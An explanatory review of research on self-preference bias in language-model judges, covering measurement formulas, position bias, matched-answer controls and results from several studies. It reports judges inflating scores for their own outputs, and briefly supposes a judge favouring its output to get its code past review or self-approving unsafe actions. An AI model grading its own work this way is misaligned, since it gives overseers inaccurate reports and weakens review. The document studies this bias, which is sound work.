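# Self-preference bias when language models judge their own outputs

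## What self-preference is and where models grade their own work

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to rate its own writing higher than the writing deserves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are also used to grade or compare outputs, and a model used this way is called a judge. Developers adopted judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because the models' verdicts looked good enough. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

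The same few models do much of the writing and much of the grading, so a judge often grades its own answers. Many studies since 2023 report that judges inflate the scores when this happens. It is hard to establish whether a particular judge does this, and why, because a good model's answers may actually be better than the others.

### Three ways to ask a judge

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three formats for judging outputs. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two outputs and picks the better one, usually with the option of calling a tie. In direct scoring, it sees one output and scores it, say from 1 to 10. With a checklist, or rubric, it sees an output and one or more yes/no criteria, such as "contains no commas", and marks each as met or unmet. The share of criteria met can serve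 as the score.

All three methods have drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Direct scores scale better but may miss small differences between two good answers, and they shift more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge changes. Checklists give finer detail, but a person or model has to write the criteria.

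The judge's prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps a good deal in mathematics. On ten questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, written before it saw the answers under review.

In a pairwise comparison, the model judges its own output directly against another model's, so a single verdict can show a preference. With scores and checklists, the judge can grade one output at a time, and a preference appears only when a researcher compares the marks it gave its own outputs with those it gave other models' outputs.

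### Reading a preference from probabilities

A judge's verdict is text like any other. Before the model prints "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and those numbers hold more than the printed letter does. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, take the probabilities of the two answer tokens and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

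confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, with the rest on other tokens. Its confidence in A is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. If we recorded only its vote for A, we couldn't tell whether its confidence was 0.51 or 0.99. The judge's self-preference score is its average confidence in its own text over many questions, and 0.5 means no preference either way. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) also defines the preference score as a probability over the vote tokens.

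The same method works for direct scores. Panickssery and colleagues ask the judge for a rating from 1 to 5 and take the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If "4" has a probability of 0.7 and "5" has a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.3. To make this comparable to a pairwise result, they divide the judge's score for its own text by the sum of its scores for both texts. Scores of 4.3 for its own text and 3.7 for the other text give about 0.54.

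Other researchers count verdicts. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, let the judge answer "A", "B" or "tie" and report how often it chose its own output. This is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish a firm choice from a nearly even one.

### Why each pair appears in both orders

Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, a bias unrelated to authorship. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then had three judges compare each pair in both orders. Claude-v1 reached the same verdict both times in only 23.8% of cases, and in 75.0% it favoured the first answer. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46.2% of cases and GPT-4 in 65.0%. This is a harsh test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

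Panickssery and colleagues had models compare summaries by different authors, which were more distinct texts, but the order of the summaries still affected the models' choices. When the summaries were swapped, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in 89%. A single vote from Llama 2 on such a pair therefore mostly reflects the order in which the summaries appear.

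An experimenter who always put the judge's own output first would therefore record a strong self-preference in a judge that had none. The standard remedy is to show every pair twice, with the outputs swapped, and combine the two results, but researchers combine them in different ways. Suppose a judge gives its own text a confidence of 0.90 when the text comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Panickssery and colleagues average the two, which yields 0.65, a moderate self-preference. Zheng and colleagues award a win only if the judge prefers the same output in both orders, so they record a tie. Chen and colleagues also call contradictory verdicts a tie, but if one order produces a winner and the other a tie, they count the win. Because of these differences, self-preference rates from different papers are not directly comparable, even for the same judge.

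### Where a model meets its own work

Models grade their own work most visibly in benchmarks. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 graded six models, including itself. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a benchmark of 500 hard prompts on which GPT-4 compared each model's output with a baseline from another version of GPT-4. Because the baseline always came from a model related to the judge, any family preference (a bias towards related models, such as others from the same developer) would have lowered the scores of unrelated models. On HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference skewed scores by up to 10 points, which could change the ranking of the leading models.

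Models also grade their own work during training, where the grades may matter more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from the model itself. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a training method for models that reason about sound, the model writes several reasoning paths for one question and a copy of the same model compares them in pairs. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and a path's reward is its average score against all the others. With four paths, one that beats two and ties with the third earns 2.5/3, or about 0.83. Training adds a weighted version of this reward to a separate reward for the final answer.

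All the paths in that scheme come from one model, so the judge can't favor its own outputs over another model's. It can still reward the features it prefers in its own writing, round after round. Pombal and colleagues warn of such a loop, in which models get better at satisfying their own preferences without getting better at the task.

*DRACO* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, compares a model that grades its own attempts with GPT-5.4 in the same role. Over 60,689 checklist verdicts, the self-grading model graded well but too leniently. It was also worse at merging lists of criteria into checklists. It kept 15.3 criteria per group, compared with GPT-5.4's 6.3, and the extra ones were criteria that every attempt passed, which provide no training signal. Of GPT-5.4's criteria, 46.5% had at least one failing attempt, compared with 31.3% of the self-grading model's. This leniency doesn't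 establish self-preference, because the model might be equally lenient toward other models' work. Testing that would require having it grade their outputs too.

Self-correction links writing and judging even more closely. The model in *CriticGen* (2026) scores its current answer, diagnoses the weaknesses, suggests a repair and rewrites the answer using the same checklist. The approach goes back to two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which a model critiques and revises its own output. If the model scores its first answer too generously, the error it overlooked remains in the next draft.

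Models also review code. Programmers submit changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they are added. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a team of agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) now reviews nearly every pull request at the company. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and a human still gives the approval. Trębacz (2025) explains in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model reviews all internal pull requests at OpenAI, where the reviewer and the generator are part of the same Codex model. OpenAI automated the check because machines produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in a post with the same title.

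Some agents check their own work without a second reviewer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of coding agents that review their own pull requests and assistants that decide whether an action they have just proposed is safe. An inflated score in these settings can lead to flawed code being accepted or an unsafe action being carried out, whereas on a benchmark it misleads people comparing models.

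### Preference, bias and the word "self"

Self-preference is when a judge chooses its own output over another's, or scores it higher, whether or not the output deserves it. Self-preference bias is the part of that preference that quality does not justify. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a reference verdict, an independent assessment of which output is better or correct. It can come from an answer key, from running the code, from human graders or from other models.

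A judge model shows self-preference when it prefers its own answer to another model's. Chen and colleagues call this legitimate when the judge's answer is correct and harmful when it is wrong. If a judge answers that February 2024 had 29 days, another model answers 28, and the judge prefers its own answer, the preference is legitimate because 2024 was a leap year. If the question were about 2023 and the answers stayed the same, the preference would be harmful. Even then, the judge may not prefer the answer because it is its own, since a judge that treats 2023 as a leap year would have accepted 29 from any model.

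Comparing two models' judgments can hint at bias without any reference verdict. If two models judge the same pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair written by each model, and they agree about quality, their confidence scores for their own summaries should add up to 1. Panickssery and colleagues found that the sum exceeded 1 for every pair of models they tested. At least one judge in each pair therefore favours its own summaries relative to the other judge, but the sum cannot show which. The excess could also come from different standards of quality rather than bias. Khullar and colleagues note that developers build different values into their models, and a model that writes the sort of summary it rates highly would produce the same excess.

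Panickssery and colleagues distinguish two readings of "self". On the prosaic reading, a model's "own text" is just the text it produced, a fact available to the experimenter but not necessarily to the judge. The intentional reading would also credit the model with some notion or representation of itself. They use the prosaic reading, as do the definitions above, so a model can prefer its own texts without recognising them, and evidence of self-preference is not enough to show that a model has a notion of itself. The prosaic reading also fits the experiments, where the same model writes and judges under different prompts, and in most set-ups the judging prompt doesn't mention the writing prompt.

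### The first reports

Three papers from 2023 drew attention to self-preference, and all three are more cautious than their reputation suggests. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and compared the win rates that model judges and humans gave to six models. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because they had little data and the differences were small, they wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. They also noted that a controlled test would be difficult because it is hard to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

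A few months later, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 16 models compare answers to 50 questions in pairs and in both orders, under aliases such as "System Star". They called a judge egocentric when it preferred its own answer. GPT-4 preferred its own answer at a rate of 0.78 and ChatGPT at 0.58, while the older InstructGPT, at 0.28, barely exceeded the 0.24 produced by random choice. When real model names replaced the aliases, GPT-4's rate fell to 0.06. This drop may not mean that GPT-4 favoured itself less, because the order of the answers now decided 79% of its comparisons, up from 23%, which left little room for a consistent preference of any kind.

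The egocentric rate counts every time a model chooses its own answer, whether or not that answer is better. Koo and colleagues concede that this may be unfair to models like ChatGPT, whose answers may be better than the others. To check, they measured how closely each model's answers resembled a reference answer and found nearly the same figure for all of them. Resemblance to a reference is only a rough measure of quality, so this is weak evidence that the models' answers were equally good.

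The label "narcissistic" comes from Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*. They built 20 evaluators on older language models (BART, T5, several GPT models and Cohere) and had them score summaries of news articles, 500 from each of two collections. These evaluators never answered a question about quality. The score was the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigned to each token of the summary, given either the article or a human-written summary:

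score = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

Evaluators tended to give higher scores to summaries from the model they were built on, especially when they had only the article to go by. Some also gave longer summaries higher scores, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their human ratings covered too few summaries and models for a firm conclusion. A more fundamental problem is that a model writes by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability, so a score that adds up those probabilities will favour the model's own text almost by construction. The result is real, but it does not necessarily carry over to a judge that reads two answers and states a preference.

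None of the three papers could explain why a judge would favour itself. Later work has five explanations to test, and more than one may apply to the same judge. The judge's output may actually be better. The judge may be poor at grading hard questions that it got wrong itself, in which case it would accept another model's wrong answer just as readily. It may recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. It may favour familiar wording, including its own, without recognising the text as its own. Or it may favour its own output because doing so advances some aim it has, such as getting its code past a reviewer.

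## Separating favouritism from deserved praise

How often a judge picks its own answers can't show favouritism by itself, because those answers may be better. Suppose it compares its answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 80 times. If its answers were better on those 80 questions, all 80 votes were deserved, but if they were better on only 50 of the 100, at least 30 were undeserved.

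In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored selections made by models, including their own. Kimi K2.6, a recent Chinese model, had the largest gap between the scores it gave itself and those it gave others, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference across the ten judges as a group, although individual judges varied a good deal.

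A judge that rarely ranks its own answers higher can still favour them unfairly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answer above a competitor's in only 30.2% of comparisons, yet it inflated its own scores more than any other judge except Gemini Flash. Its answers were so far behind that the inflated scores still left them near the bottom. Terra, a GPT model, showed the reverse pattern. It gave its own answers 0.75 points less than other judges gave them but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, which can happen when a judge scores everyone strictly.

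### The two parts of the bias

To measure bias, we have to compare the judge's preference with a reference verdict. Roytburg and colleagues define bias as the judge's average confidence in its own output minus its accuracy, which is the share of questions on which that output really is better. The average confidence combines deserved self-preference, which is the judge's average confidence in its own output when that output is better, with unearned self-preference, which is the same average when it is worse.

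self-preference = accuracy × deserved self-preference + (1 − accuracy) × unearned self-preference

Subtracting accuracy from both sides and rearranging gives:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned self-preference − accuracy × (1 − deserved self-preference)

The formula takes the credit the judge gives its worse outputs and subtracts the credit it withholds from its better ones.

Suppose a judge's own answers are truly better on 60 of 100 questions, and it votes for itself with an average confidence of 0.9 on those 60 and 0.4 on the other 40. The undeserved credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the withheld credit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. Subtracting the share of questions on which the judge is better from its overall confidence in itself gives the same result, since (0.54 + 0.16) − 0.60 = 0.10.

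The two parts can cancel. If the same judge's confidence in its better answers dropped from 0.9 to about 0.73, the amount it withholds would also be 0.16, and the total bias would be zero even though it still gave its worse answers a confidence of 0.4. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on unearned self-preference instead of the total.

The total is also misleading when a judge can't tell good answers from bad. A judge that picks at random has a confidence of 0.5 on every question, so the formula reduces to 0.5 − accuracy. Its measured bias is 0.40 if its own answers are better on 10 questions in 100 and −0.40 if they are better on 90, even though it has no preference for or against its own answers.

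All of this requires a reference verdict for every question, and getting one always takes effort or money. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that researchers had not established a method for separating ability from bias without gold-standard verdicts or human annotation.

### Answer keys

The most trustworthy reference is an answer key or, for code, a set of tests. Both are easy to apply and unaffected by writing style. However, they work only for a narrow range of tasks, which excludes persuasive essays, for example, and a good judge makes few errors to study.

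Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues introduced the distinction between legitimate and harmful self-preference. They tested 11 judges on 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of programming tasks. The judges were all open models: five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, written 3B and 72B), four Llama models and two Gemma-2 models. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often given different judges different opponents, which makes the judges' self-preference rates hard to compare. The judges gave their verdict as a single letter, without reasoning first.

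To check whether the preferences were deserved, they kept only the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. When both are right or both are wrong, the answer key gives a judge no reason to prefer either one.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between the two abilities of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on knowledge questions and 0.90 in code. They also voted for their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, and those votes were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer over another model's and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 97.3% of the time in mathematics, 84.1% on knowledge questions and 85.1% in code. For Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker judge, the figures were 51.8%, 33.3% and 53.4%.

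The results differ when the judge's own answer is wrong. The table gives some of Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' results. The "deserved share" is the percentage of a judge's votes for itself that were correct, and the other columns show how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one.

| Judge | Deserved share, mathematics | Unearned, mathematics | Unearned, knowledge | Unearned, code |
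|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

It may seem odd that 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself in mathematics were deserved while it also backed itself in 86% of its failures. The percentages have different denominators. Imagine a judge that is right on 95 questions and wrong on 5, and that votes for itself on 92 of the 95 and on 4 of the 5. Of its 96 votes for itself, 92 were deserved, which is 96%. Its unearned self-preference is still 4 out of 5, or 80%. (The deserved share is also a different quantity from the deserved self-preference in the formula above, which would be 92 out of 95.)

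Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to harmful self-preference when they err. The trend is clear on knowledge questions and weaker in code. In mathematics, much of the trend comes from the Qwen models, where harmful self-preference rises from 57.5% in the smallest to 86.2% in the largest. It barely changes between the 3B Llama model and the newest 70B one.

The 86.2% is an average over seven opponents, each weighted equally. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but in only 53.3% and 50.0% of cases against the two strongest, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A 72B model rarely fails a mathematics problem that a much smaller model solves. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, they had only 20 failures to work with for this judge, compared with 144 for Llama-3.2-3B, so several of the perfect scores must rest on a handful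 of questions.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) provides some independent support for the pattern. DeepSeek-V3's own judgments gave it a 73% win rate against other models, but its win rate by the answer key was 66%. It judged its own answers more accurately overall than the smaller Llama-4-Scout judged its own, but less accurately when the answer was wrong.

None of these figures shows that the judges favoured answers because they were their own. The matched-answer control tests for that by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's.

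### Human ratings

Most of what people ask chatbots to write has no answer key. Human ratings can replace one, but collecting them takes many people. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,364 outputs that nine models wrote in response to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated every output on six qualities, such as completeness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source, producing more than 96,000 ratings. The nine models then scored the same outputs with the same instructions.

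One could simply subtract the human score from the judge's score. But judges differ in strictness, as Terra's medical scores show, and a lenient judge would appear biased towards everybody. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own outputs + bonus for its family's outputs + error

Leniency measures how generous a judge is in general, and sensitivity measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-preference bias is the extra score a judge gives its own output when humans rated that output the same as another model's. In the paper's illustration, leniency is zero, sensitivity is 0.8 and the self-preference bias is 0.25. If humans rate two outputs at 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's output 0.4 and its own 0.65. The separate family bonus accounts for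 a preference for related models, so that this preference doesn't distort the estimate of self-preference bias.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias. Llama 3 8B marked its own work down, mainly because it gave itself low scores for faithfulness, on which human raters saw little difference between models. Most judges showed more bias on open-ended questions than on summaries.

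The effects are small in absolute terms. Average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-preference bias was about 0.02. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was also about 0.02, so the choice of judge could determine which one scores higher.

The human annotators' agreement was low after correcting for chance, which limits how far we can trust their scores. All three agreed 81% of the time, but nearly all the scores were high, so they would often have agreed by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged only 0.28, though it reached 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness.

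Noisy human ratings can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose one model writes better answers than its rivals, but the annotators give them all full marks, so the regression treats the answers as equally good. If that model, acting as a judge, correctly scores its own answers higher, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and a related one. If a judge favours some feature that humans don't care about, the regression can count that as a preference for the judge's own outputs.

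The estimates hardly changed when they controlled for length. Removing the two weakest models shrank the biases slightly, but those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. They also replaced the human scores with scores from judges in a different model family and found the same models biased. This makes it less likely that careless annotators produced the result, though using models as a reference introduces its own problems.

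### Panels of other models

A panel of models costs far less than thousands of hours of annotation and can be used to grade any kind of output. In *Beyond the Surface*, Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different team from Wei-Lin Chen's) took the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference verdict. They drew 500 prompts from each of three collections, covering general instructions, German-to-English translation and truthfulness. A judge's bias is the win rate it gives itself minus the win rate the panel gives it, which is the formula above with the panel in place of an answer key.

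Two of their results show why the panel's preference rate has to be subtracted from the model's own. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 93.0% of cases. The panel preferred them in 92.4%, so the model's bias was 0.6 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another reasoning model of the same size, preferred its own answers only 53.8% of the time against the same opponent, but the panel preferred them 49.0% of the time. Its bias was therefore 4.8 points, eight times that of QwQ-32B. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B had a negative bias of -2.2 points, preferring its own answers 52.3% of the time compared with the panel's 54.5%.

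Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues also found that bias shrinks as models grow. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) had a bias of 41.7 points and the 14B version had 2.1. This result is not directly comparable with Wei-Lin Chen's finding that stronger models are worse, because the two studies used different tasks and measured different quantities. The total bias is unearned self-preference multiplied by the share of questions the judge gets wrong, which falls as models improve. A model that favoured itself in 90% of its failures but failed on only 5 questions in 100 would add just 4.5 points to its total.

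The smallest model's very large bias probably comes from random voting rather than favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues reused the data and found that this model's average confidence in its own losing answers was 49.8%, about what a coin toss would produce. A model that loses nearly every comparison and votes at random will have a large positive bias by this measure.

The results for commercial models are less certain. Claude-3.5-Haiku changed its verdict in more than 45% of cases when the two answers swapped places. In the remaining cases, it preferred its own answer 96.6% of the time, while the panel preferred Claude's answer 88.0% of the time. But excluding the inconsistent verdicts probably excludes the closest contests, which would raise even a fair judge's win rate. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues say only that the model may be biased.

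The method relies on each panel member's own bias being small, or on the biases scattering around zero so that they cancel when averaged. This is reasonable for the quirks of individual models, but not for a preference they share. Suppose all three panel members overrate the judge's tidy, confident style by 5 points and the judge overrates it by 8. Averaging the panel's scores doesn't remove the shared 5 points, so the measured bias is 3 instead of 8. If the panel instead shares a preference for the opponent's style, a fair judge will look biased towards itself.

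Models plausibly share preferences, because developers train them on overlapping text and with similar methods. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues chose panel members from outside the model families they were testing and capped the length of answers. Both precautions help, but neither would remove a preference that most chatbots share. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the same panel for some of their tests, warn that its verdicts may carry biases unrelated to authorship and recommend human labels for future work.

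Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared their panel with people on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and the humans gave it 63%, but they agreed on only 74 of the individual pairs. Graders voting independently at those rates would have agreed on about 54.

Those 26 disagreements affect some measurements more than others. Suppose a flawless judge's answers are truly better on 50 of 100 questions, and a panel gets 13 verdicts wrong in each direction. The panel also gives the judge 50 wins, so the total bias is correctly zero. But the judge actually won 13 of the 50 questions that the panel counts as losses. It correctly votes for itself on those 13, which gives it a measured unearned self-preference of 26%. In some of the real disagreements, the human labels may be wrong rather than the panel's verdicts, but any unreliable reference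 has this effect.

A cheaper variant uses the other judges' scores as the reference. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, takes the average score a judge gives itself minus the average it gives the other models, then subtracts the same gap as measured by the other judges. If a judge gives itself 8 and the others 5, while its peers give it 7 and the others 6, its self-preference is (8 − 5) − (7 − 6) = 2 points. The first subtraction removes the judge's overall strictness, and the second removes the difference in quality as its peers rate it.

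By this measure, Grok 4.5 favoured itself by a negligible 0.11 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three judges, so someone who looked only at its scores might have concluded that it did not favour itself. However, each estimate relies on only two peers, so one peer that gives unusual scores can change the result considerably.

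### Résumés and the limits of "equal quality"

Employers now use language models to screen applications written with language models. There is no correct answer to which résumé reads better, so Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tried to hold quality equal by design. They took 2,245 real résumés from before such tools were common, deleted each opening summary, and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. A judge model then saw two summaries of the same person in random order, one its own and one by the applicant or another model, and picked the stronger.

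The summaries therefore describe the same candidate but are written differently, and a model may simply write better ones. To account for this, Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for measurable features of the text, including length, vocabulary, tone and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them.

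After the statistical controls, the five largest models chose their own summaries more often than the human ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Mistral-7B had a gap of 28 points, and the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, had none. Xu and colleagues compared three of the judges with human annotators, and all three kept choosing their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the applicant's. In simulated hiring rounds, with ten résumés competing for four interviews, applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist.

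The controls for word count and tone do not capture whether a summary makes a good case for the applicant. The models also summarised the full résumé, while many applicants had used their summary section for something else. One human example opens by saying that the writer wants a customer service job, whereas GPT-4o's summary for the same person lists a degree, two languages and several past jobs. The judges saw only the summaries and had instructions to consider skills and experience, so preferring the summary that shows more of both is hardly favouritism.

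Xu and colleagues addressed part of this problem by running a second version in which they told the models to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing claims. By their formula, GPT-4o's gap falls from 82 points to about 49, and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to about 64. Both models still show the preference, but a good part of GPT-4o's seems to have come from content. The remaining preference could still include some deserved credit for clearer prose.

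The human comparison should settle that, but it is small. Each annotator rated 30 pairs and three annotators covered each match-up, so each match-up has at most 90 judgements.

Most of the effect disappears when models compare their own summaries with another model's instead of a human's. After the statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5 points over Llama-3.3-70B's and by 12 over GPT-4o's. Llama-3.3-70B showed little preference either way, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. With human verdicts as the reference, none of the three had a statistically significant bias towards itself. The estimate for Llama-3.3-70B against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a margin of error from −22 to 47. Much of the large gap against human applicants may therefore reflect a general preference for machine-written summaries, which would also benefit applicants who used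 a rival model. A panel of models would be poorly suited to testing this, since its members may well share that preference.

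## Separating favouritism from mistakes on hard questions

A judge can vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Unearned self-preference covers only questions where the judge's own answer was worse, and the judge tends to find those hard.

Roytburg and colleagues compare this to a student who can't solve a problem in a written exam and then meets the same problem as a multiple-choice question. The student may guess or rely on a superficial cue, such as which option sounds most confident. A student who guesses will pick their old answer about half the time, but one who follows a cue may pick it far more often if that answer happens to have the cue.

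Most judges also accept some of the same wrong answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors and were lenient towards the strongest models. They jointly accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that humans rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers. A strong model grading its own answers will therefore accept some mistakes that other judges would also accept.

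### The matched-answer control

To find out how much of the error needs a "self", Roytburg and colleagues start with a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's answer, according to the reference verdict. They then look for other models whose answers also lost to that opponent's answer. The judge compares each of these substitutes with the opponent's answer, in both orders, and they record its confidence in the substitute. If several substitutes exist, they average the results. The last step is a subtraction:

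difference = confidence in own losing answer − confidence in other models' losing answers

If a judge errs only because the question is hard, it should err equally in both comparisons, so the difference should be about zero. A judge that favours itself should rate its own losing answer higher than the question's difficulty alone would explain.

In the earlier example, the judge lost on 40 of 100 questions and gave its own answers to those 40 an average confidence of 0.40. Suppose it gives other models' wrong answers to the same questions an average of 0.35. Then only 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.35) = 0.02 of the 0.16 undeserved credit in the bias formula depends on authorship. The judge would give the remaining 0.14 to other models' wrong answers as well.

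Roytburg and colleagues then test whether the average difference is reliably above zero. They divide it by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the 40 differences in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.032 and the test statistic is about 1.6, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With 400 questions and the same average and standard deviation, the statistic would be 5. The test can therefore fail to detect favouritism in a judge that rarely fails, because there are few questions to test it on.

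### What remains after the control

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 pairs of answers in reruns of four earlier studies. The reruns covered the answer-key tests by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, the panel-based tests by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, the news summaries used by Panickssery and colleagues, and a reading-comprehension task from *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in these experiments.

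The 89.6% figure is an average of percentage reductions, one for each combination of judge and task. It doesn't mean that 89.6% of individual verdicts were free of favouritism, although the plain-language summary by Roytburg and colleagues describes it as a share of "reported instances". It matches the average over the 50 tests that don't involve news summaries, and including the other four raises the average to 93.5%. Some reductions exceed 100% because the difference turned negative, and these pull the average up.

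With the control, 28 of the 54 tests in the main results remain statistically significant. The difference is zero or negative in 21 of the 54 (39%). Even in the 28 significant tests, the control removes about three-quarters of the original figure on average.

The table gives some of Roytburg and colleagues' results. The middle columns show the judge's average confidence in its own losing answers and then in other models' losing answers. The last column shows how many of the judge's own answers lost.

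| Judge | Task | Own | Others' | Difference (points) | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Code | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
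| Llama-3.2-3B | Knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Self-preference remains most consistently in Qwen2.5-72B, with a significant difference on all three tasks with answer keys. Its starting figure in mathematics is lower than the 86.2% that Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues reported, partly because Chen's team counted votes and gave every opponent equal weight. Llama-3.3-70B favours its own answers on knowledge questions but not in mathematics, so a result for one task doesn't carry over to another.

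Uncorrected results for single opponents can be misleading. When Qwen2.5-72B failed a mathematics problem that Mistral-7B had solved, it preferred its own answer with 99.6% confidence. But when other models' wrong answers replaced its own, it still preferred them with 94.7% confidence, so most of the apparent self-preference was a general preference against Mistral-7B's answer. Some of the answers marked wrong may also have been correct, because the mathematics problems were graded by exact string matching, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

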